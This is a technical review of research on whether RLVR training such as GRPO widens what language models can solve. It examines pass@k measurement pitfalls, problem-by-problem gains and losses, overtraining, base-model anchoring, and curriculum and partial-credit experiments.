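The results at the largest k are somewhat uncertain. If each puzzle has a fixed success rate, doubling k can add at most twice as much to pass@k as the previous doubling did. But on 20-vertex graph colouring, the starting model gained 4 percentage points from 512 to 1,024 samples and 36 from 1,024 to 2,048. Chance alone would rarely cause such a jump. The last results may come from separate runs or changed settings, in which case the starting model's late recovery is less certain than the curves suggest.

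A model can also fail a puzzle because it puts its answer in the wrong format. *Scaling Up RL* reports that NVIDIA's starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic because it put answers in a LaTeX box instead of the required answer tags. After training, it scored well on these tasks. It is unknown how much of the overall gain on logic puzzles came from correcting the format.

Suppose a model gets a puzzle right half the time but uses the required tags only once in a hundred tries. Its measured pass@1 is 0.5%, and its pass@128 is 47%. If training teaches it only to use the tags, its pass@1 rises to 50%. This would look like a new ability, although the model could already solve the puzzle.

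Wu and colleagues corrected for formatting problems by clarifying the prompts and accepting more answer formats, such as boxed answers, LaTeX fractions and untidy lists. The score on hard graph colouring still rose from 12% to 96% at k = 1, so formatting can't explain most of that gain unless the corrections missed something. NVIDIA also found that training often brought little improvement in some categories, including code puzzles and games, and attributed this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

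The repairs mainly addressed the starting model's habits, so the repaired tests could understate what NVIDIA's model can solve. On power functions, NVIDIA's model stayed at exactly 90.1% from 8 attempts to 1,024. If it were only less likely to find the remaining answers, the extra attempts should have raised its score. A fixed habit, perhaps in rounding or notation, could explain the plateau even if the model had lost no mathematical ability.

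### Lucky answers and familiar tests

*Beyond Pass@k* gives an extreme example of lucky guessing, a probability task with only 30 possible answers in the test set. With 8,192 samples, the base model reached 100%, but blind guessing would have too.

Its alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the responses are correct. With 30 possible answers, guessing is right 3.3% of the time, so a threshold somewhat above that would screen out most problems solved by luck. On a harder version of the task, the base model scored well at thresholds below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the 2.5% threshold. Most of the problems it appeared able to solve had success rates that guessing could produce.

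Higher thresholds measure how reliably a model solves problems. A problem for which the model finds a valid proof one time in twenty doesn't count as covered at τ = 20% or 80%. Averaged over five tasks, the base model covered 14.9% of problems at τ = 20%, and the GRPO-trained model covered 22.7%. At 80%, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. These results show that GRPO made the model more reliable, which neither side disputes.

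Yue and colleagues had two more answers to the guessing objection. They repeated their check of AIME derivations on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 followed a similar pattern.

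Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about a larger model in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version, and had an 8-billion-parameter model check the reasoning as well as the answer. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual. But when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 all the way to k = 1,024.

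The automatic judge is a weak point, because at large k a few mistakes can change whether a problem counts as solved. If a model reaches the right answer by luck 20 times and the judge accepts 5% of bad derivations, there is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one. If a model has only one valid derivation and the judge rejects it, the problem counts as unsolved. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by checking each response several times and reading doubtful cases themselves. The lead on AIME remained whether they required one, most or all of the checks to accept a response.

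Earlier exposure to the test can also help the base model. The gap between the base and trained models was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after Qwen2.5's training data ended. On older sets such as MATH-500, both models eventually solved nearly everything, and Wen and colleagues can't tell whether the base model worked out the answers or had memorised them. But the trained model doesn't always do better on a new test. On AIME 2025, Wu and colleagues found two gains and four losses for NVIDIA's first version.

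The two teams also disagree about code. Wen and colleagues report that AceReason's 7-billion-parameter model beat its distilled starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, with up to 1,024 samples. Wu and colleagues tested the same two models with 2,048 samples and found almost no difference. On version 5, the trained model scored 62.5% and the starting model 62.8%. The extra samples may have closed the gap, or the teams' settings may have differed.

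### What the sampler leaves out

Yue et al. and Wu et al. both sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. This top-p setting keeps the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest.

These settings can prevent a model from ever using a less likely method. Suppose a single token decides between two methods, which the model would choose 90% and 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.6 changes this to 97.5% and 2.5%, and top-p then removes the second method. The model could answer 8,192 times without ever trying it. If the original split were 80% and 20%, both methods would remain possible.

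Training makes such lopsided choices more common, so part of the measured shrinkage may come from the sampler. Yue and colleagues partly tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Repeating Wu and colleagues' counts at a temperature of 1 without top-p would show how many of the 163 or 175 questions counted as lost NVIDIA's model can still solve.

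Limits on response length can favour the trained model. On AIME 2024, NVIDIA's starting model averaged 16,363 tokens per response, and the trained model 7,786. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, but the 16,384-token limit that Yue and colleagues used in most of their tests would have cut off many of the starting model's responses before they reached an answer.

### Beyond which base model, and at what k?

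A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have a success rate above zero, however many attempts it makes. After 8,192 attempts without a success, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about one in 2,700. After 64, the limit is 4.6%, so the model may still have considerable ability to solve the problem.

AceReason's developers reported four AIME 2024 problems that their trained model solved but its starting model did not, with 64 samples each. Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model, which solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. They published a correct line of reasoning for each problem.

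Some researchers prefer a small k because a model is then less likely to solve a problem by luck. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 for this reason. But 32 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 9%, so the test can't distinguish a new ability from one that was previously rare.

Yue and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning might find solutions the base model gives only once in 100,000 tries, and they don't claim that such training can never take a model beyond its base.

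The choice of base model matters as much as k. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the pretrained Qwen model it was built from at every k they tested. NVIDIA started from a smaller distilled model of the same kind, so its trained versions might solve fewer problems than their starting checkpoint but still more than the original pretrained model.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) shows this dependence in experiments on a single pretraining checkpoint. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the checkpoint raised pass@32 on GSM8K, but reinforcement learning after fine-tuning only sharpened the model. Either result alone could easily lead to the wrong general conclusion.

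### Larger models and later tests

In a 2025 NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues reported a preliminary test on Mistral's Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained purely with RLVR. It also did not outperform its base model at large k. Wu and colleagues' results for 14-billion-parameter models are consistent with this, although the net losses are small.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found an exception when a model can use a search tool, in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 questions. They then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching or answering per attempt.

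| Test, 100 questions each | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last kind of question, the models were nearly tied at one attempt, and the trained model's lead grew as the number of attempts, k, increased, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Fine-tuning on worked examples of the same 200 questions reduced the number solved to 73, so exposure to the questions alone doesn't explain the gain.

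The numbers are small, though. The model had no training in mathematics, so its three gains and three losses in that subject give an idea of the noise. Although the run lasted 1,000 steps, it produced only 16,000 responses (ten passes through 200 questions, with eight responses each), far fewer than the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tried to explain why results differ between subjects. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued with GRPO. GRPO on the common digits reduced pass@k. On the rare digits, it raised pass@k at first but lowered it later as the network forgot the common ones. Pass@k didn't fall in this way when a network started from random weights.

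They argue that language models behave similarly. Training on hard problems widens what a model can solve, but in a familiar subject such as mathematics, the model also forgets how to solve other problems, which hides the gain. On an unfamiliar task, the model has little to forget. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports the claim about familiar subjects, reporting that some previously unsolved problems become solvable while a larger number stop being solvable.

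The second part fits the graph-colouring and BoxNet results, but training can still narrow what a model can solve on an unfamiliar task. NVIDIA's starting model solved only 4% of the leg-counting puzzles on the first attempt, about as low as on BoxNet. After training, the model did much better on the first attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% of the puzzles, while the starting model solved 40%.

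## Problem-by-problem tracking and tasks the base model fails

Pass@k is an average over problems, so it shows only the net effect of gains and losses. If training makes 10 problems solvable and 14 others unsolvable, the score falls by as much as if the model had lost 4 problems and gained none. To measure gains and losses separately, researchers have tracked individual problems through training and have trained models on tasks that the base model fails. RLVR makes some new problems solvable, but in mathematics it often loses more than it gains. On the best-documented task that the base model never solved, long training worked only with extra help.

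### Equal starts, different ends

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared NVIDIA's ProRL model with its distilled starting model on 1,060 competition problems, drawing 128 responses per problem from each model. The starting model solved two of the AIME 2024 problems 14 times each, while the trained model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Yang split the responses into two halves and found the same contrast in both, so luck can't explain it.

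Such splits lower pass@k even if the average success rate stays the same. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@256 is then about 92%. If training raises one success rate to 2% and reduces the other to zero, the average is still 1%, but pass@256 across the two problems falls to about 50%.

Across the models Yang studied, training improved results on most hard problems. The losses at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On these, the trained models nearly always finished normally and boxed an answer, but kept repeating the same wrong one. They still failed on most of these problems when Yang had them continue from up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model. This makes it less likely that sampling settings merely hid a method the trained models could still use.

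Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss with 128 samples. Wu and colleagues tested the same two models on more problems with up to 8,192 samples and found more losses than gains.

Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO in four ways, one of them with a weak KL penalty. All four versions, including the one with the penalty, fell behind the base model at about 200 samples and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

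### Gains and losses over 20 epochs

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with 8 responses per problem and no KL penalty. It tested checkpoints on 976 other problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 256 responses was correct.

The base model solved 711 of these problems and missed 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of the 265 and failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. The net loss was 114 problems, or 12% of the total. Over the six checkpoints tested, 134 of the 265 counted as solved at least once, so many gains were brief or accidental.

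Chance explains some of the gains and losses. A problem with a success rate of one in 300 has a 43% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. But an unchanged model would gain about as many problems as it lost, so chance can't explain why there were 152 losses and only 38 gains. The losses also include 32 problems that the base model had solved at least five times.

The gains are less certain. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more correct responses at epoch 20. The base model had solved 61 of the lost problems exactly once, and on a second test it would probably miss a quarter to half of those and solve about as many new ones. Chance alone could therefore produce 15 to 30 gains or more. Testing the base model twice would show how many of the 38 gains are real. The 70 gains at epoch 2 are harder to attribute to chance.

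In the problem-by-problem tracking, the base model solves 71% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but in the main results it solves 78.5%. Different rules for accepting answers might explain the difference.

The proposed explanation for the losses is overtraining. If a model gets one response in eight right, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training can make the model more reliable on the problem but can't raise pass@256, and it may narrow its behaviour elsewhere. The share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64% during the run. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on the two mid-difficulty benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

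The later epochs were therefore a poor trade-off, but they repeated a small set of problems. At NVIDIA's settings, 2,000 steps amount to about four passes through its 136,000 questions. The overtraining result points to a risk of repeating problems, and may not apply equally to a long run on fresh ones.

Tang and colleagues saw a similar early peak in discovery with their trillion-parameter model. Its pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that the model had stopped discovering new solutions. But they didn't track individual problems, so they can't rule out that it kept learning to solve some while losing the ability to solve others.

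### Training on one level of difficulty

Other runs in the overtraining study updated the model only on problems it currently solved in 0, 1, 4 or 8 of 8 attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the decline tended to grow with the number of successes.

Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from a group of eight wrong responses. These runs gave every wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so the model could still learn from such a group by making those responses less likely.

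The experiment therefore varied both the difficulty of the problems and the kind of answer the model learned from. The model learned only from wrong answers on problems with no successes, and only from right answers on problems with eight. Penalising wrong answers spreads probability over the alternatives, which might raise pass@256 even on problems of medium difficulty. A run that penalised only the wrong answers on problems solved four times out of eight would help separate the two explanations.

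Using this idea, the researchers built a training method that gives the most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. Its pass@256 equalled or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, whereas a standard policy-gradient method lost 9.8 points on OlympiadBench. However, the new method's accuracy on the first attempt was lower. On OlympiadBench, it scored 37.1% at pass@1, while GRPO scored 39.6%. Each result comes from a single training run.

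### How a failed problem can help later

GRPO can also learn from a problem that the model fails at first. If the model has a 1% success rate on a problem, it has a 92% chance of failing all eight attempts in one pass through the data. But over 20 passes it makes 160 attempts and has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Training on other problems may also raise the success rate in the meantime.

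*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained models without giving them the correct answers. Its experiments included 3,795 problems that the model had failed on all eight attempts at the start. As training went on, the cumulative share of these problems solved rose to about 65%. More attempts alone would raise that share, but cumulative average accuracy also reached about 49%, which is too high to come from occasional lucky answers.

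However, a model sometimes produces correct responses to a problem during training and still doesn't learn to solve it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines problems that models initially solved less than 10% of the time. On 30% of these problems, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, produced correct responses during training but still had a success rate below 10% at the end of all three runs. It learned another 26% in all three.

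They tried replaying old successes so that every group had one, widening the clipping margin, removing the KL penalty, using groups of 64 responses and fine-tuning on correct solutions. None of these closed the gap. Another language model judged that the correct answers to these problems often followed bad reasoning, and learning from other problems transferred poorly to them. Performance on some of these problems improved suddenly in longer runs, but validation scores fell at the same time.

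The KL penalty wasn't the obstacle for these problems, so replacing the reference model, which also relaxes the penalty, is unlikely to help with them either.

### How rare solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* sorts problems into four groups according to how often the base model solves them.

| Group | Base model's success |
|---|---|
| Easy | More than 60% of attempts |
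| Reachable | 10% to 60% of attempts |
| Boundary | Less than 10% of attempts, but pass@256 above 40% |
| Out of reach | Pass@256 of 40% or less |

Its explanation for the losses is a model with two kinds of response to a problem, one correct and one incorrect. If the correct kind has probability w, there is a (1 − w)^G chance that a group of G responses contains no correct one. When that happens, GRPO gets no learning signal from the problem, but updates on other problems keep concentrating the policy's probability on the responses it already favors. By the time a correct response is sampled, training may have made the correct kind too rare to recover.

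In the simplest version, the policy eventually gives only one kind of response to each problem, always correct if w was above some threshold and always incorrect if it was below. This can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, because the policy solves some problems every time and stops solving others altogether. The two-mode model assumes this outcome and doesn't derive it from GRPO.

#### An anchor on selected problems

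The proposed remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, first samples eight responses to each training problem from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, the policy trains on that problem with ordinary GRPO. If none are correct, a KL penalty towards the base model replaces the reward signal on that problem. The base model is retested every 100 steps, and about 70% of the problems end up protected.

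The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B for 1,000 updates, with 2,048 responses per update. The table gives scores on the competition benchmark Omni-MATH. Its last column comes from a separate analysis of 3,000 problems.

| Training | Runs | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 10.2 | 69.1 | |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | −39 |
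| GRPO with selective anchor | 3 | 29.0 | 73.0 | +2 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on all problems | 1 | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| GRPO, random 70% protected | 1 | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| GRPO, protected problems left out | 1 | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| GRPO, stopped at update 300 | 1 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |

The selective anchor improved both scores with every seed, and each score's standard deviation across seeds was below one point. It is therefore better tested than most remedies in this field.

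Leaving the protected problems out of training removed more than two-thirds of the boundary loss. This fits poorly with the two-mode explanation, in which a lack of learning signal on those problems puts them at risk. Part of the benefit probably came from training less overall, since protecting problems at random also helped. Stopping early gave almost the same pass@1 as the full run with less than half the boundary loss, so the last 700 updates seem to have reduced coverage without improving pass@1.

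The size of the losses is uncertain. GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model could solve, compared with 91 when the anchor was used. But an appendix table lists only 201 GRPO losses across all groups, and this total can't be smaller than the boundary losses if both counts cover the same problems. The benchmark scores don't depend on these counts.

### Why a reset can't protect lost solutions

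The anchor measures divergence on the policy's own responses, as the usual penalty does, so it has to be applied before the policy stops producing a solution. After that, it has almost no effect on that solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* acknowledges this limit, even though its reference is always the base model.

Resetting the reference to the current policy makes recovery harder still. Suppose the base model gives a correct solution 1% of the time, and training has cut that to one in a million. With the base model as the reference, the log ratio is −9.2 on the rare occasions when the policy writes the solution, so the response earns a small bonus of 9.2β. After a reset, the bonus is zero. If the policy later relearns the solution and gives it 1% of the time again, the response incurs a penalty of 9.2β relative to the new reference.

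At NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, both the bonus and the charge are below 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. NVIDIA's penalty therefore offered little protection of this kind for the resets to remove. The selective anchor uses a coefficient of 1.0, and no reward opposes it on the protected problems.

To preserve rare solutions across resets, a developer would need to keep the original model, or a store of its correct responses, as well as the newer reference. The developer could then anchor risky problems to the original and reset the reference for the rest. RLoop instead returns the policy itself to an earlier checkpoint. No experiment has combined the selective anchor with reference resets.

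### A programming task with no initial success

Impressive results from leading models don't show what reinforcement learning adds, because they don't show what the same models could do before it. For example, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Smaller experiments can compare a model before and after reinforcement learning.

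*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of programming tasks called DELTA. Its main test of new abilities is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about routing robots that carry strips of coloured tape. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the game, so models couldn't have seen solutions during pretraining. In the family of problems they studied most closely, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

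The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures imply, with 95% confidence, that its average success rate was below about one in 4,300. This is much stronger evidence of failure than 128 failed attempts at a single problem.

They trained on 742 problems of the same kind, with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. When only a program that passed every test earned a reward, the model learned nothing. Switching to partial credit for the fraction of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but almost no programs were fully correct.

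Sun and colleagues then continued training from that checkpoint, again rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs did. Then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%, and the final model solved the test problems too. They call this jump *grokking*, a term for delayed generalisation in neural networks.

Partial credit probably mattered because it made complete successes just frequent enough to learn from. Each step had 768 responses, so a success rate of 0.1% would yield about one correct program every one or two steps. GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 a large advantage, and a model can slowly improve from such rare successes. At the starting model's success rate, correct programs would have been much rarer or absent.

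This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure that the base model could not, in practice, have found by itself. No one showed the model a solution, and the run used neither a KL penalty nor resets. Partial credit gives the model extra information about the task, but NVIDIA's long runs also gave partial credit for code.

#### Where the recipe fails

Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder Manufactoria family, the model passed slightly more tests but never produced a fully correct program.

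Easier tasks could replace partial credit if they had the right structure. The model trained first on basic problems, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. It almost completely mastered the target task after training on the family that involved matching patterns of colours. When the intermediate family instead treated the colours as binary digits and compared numbers, success on the target stayed low.

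In a separate experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate reached 60% to 70% on some problems that combined skills it had practised separately, but stayed near zero on special cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as paths that repeat perfectly.

In one Manufactoria run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the task. A developer could therefore lose the gains by training too long, and might also miss the jump in performance by stopping during the early plateau.

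### A curriculum with a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to widen the range of ordinary mathematics problems that models can solve. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in three rounds.

Each round began by sampling 256 responses to each training problem, with three random seeds, to find which problems the student model could solve. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near or beyond the student's limit, and the student was fine-tuned on them. Finally, the student trained with GRPO on problems in a difficulty range chosen to include both hard ones and some it could already solve.

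Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum-trained model solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a test problem. It failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded, leaving 350 unsolved.

Cai and colleagues' count of 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looks wrong, because the model's pass@256 scores imply about 53. With that model excluded, the curriculum solved 173 of 452 previously unsolved cases, or 38%, so the broad result doesn't depend on this count.

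The causes are hard to separate because the curriculum added teacher solutions, selected problems by difficulty and restarted training in rounds. Cai and colleagues don't report a run with the teacher's solutions alone or an ordinary RLVR run of the same length, and they don't give the number of training steps. The teacher supplied only a few dozen solutions per round, but even a few examples can teach a model to organise its work or finish an answer properly.

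Some starting scores were suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model distilled for reasoning, scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 at pass@1. Response limits or answer formatting may have lowered its score. If so, some of the apparent gain in ability could come from learning to give answers that the checker accepts.

### What longer training adds by itself

The table lists the help provided in each experiment separately from the training. The second column gives the number of failed attempts used to classify each problem as unsolved.

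| Experiment | Failed attempts per problem | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactoria, colour sequences | 128 | None | No progress |
| Same task | 128 | Partial credit for about 100 steps | Nearly 100% after about 450 more steps |
| Same task | 128 | Easier tasks with similar structure | Nearly complete mastery |
| Same task | 128 | Easier tasks with different structure | Low success |
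| Mathematics curriculum | 256 | Teacher solutions and selected difficulty | 226 of 538 cases solved |
| Overtraining study | 256 | None | 38 of 265 problems solved at the end, down from 70 |

Longer training alone achieved nothing on Manufactoria, but it was essential once partial credit had produced a few successes. A run stopped 400 steps after the switch would have looked like a failure.

Problems gained can also greatly outnumber problems lost when a model is fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that learned to write formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, it solved 33 problems that its fine-tuned starting model had failed with 256 samples, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. The gap between the two models was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, so the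 starting model might have solved some of the 33 with more samples. Without a comparison of run lengths, the result doesn't show how much long training contributed.

The choice of problems matters as well as the length of the run. Nguyen and colleagues trained language models on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and the models improved mostly on the easy ones and only marginally on the hard ones. Yet the hard problems did most to expand the range of problems the models could solve.
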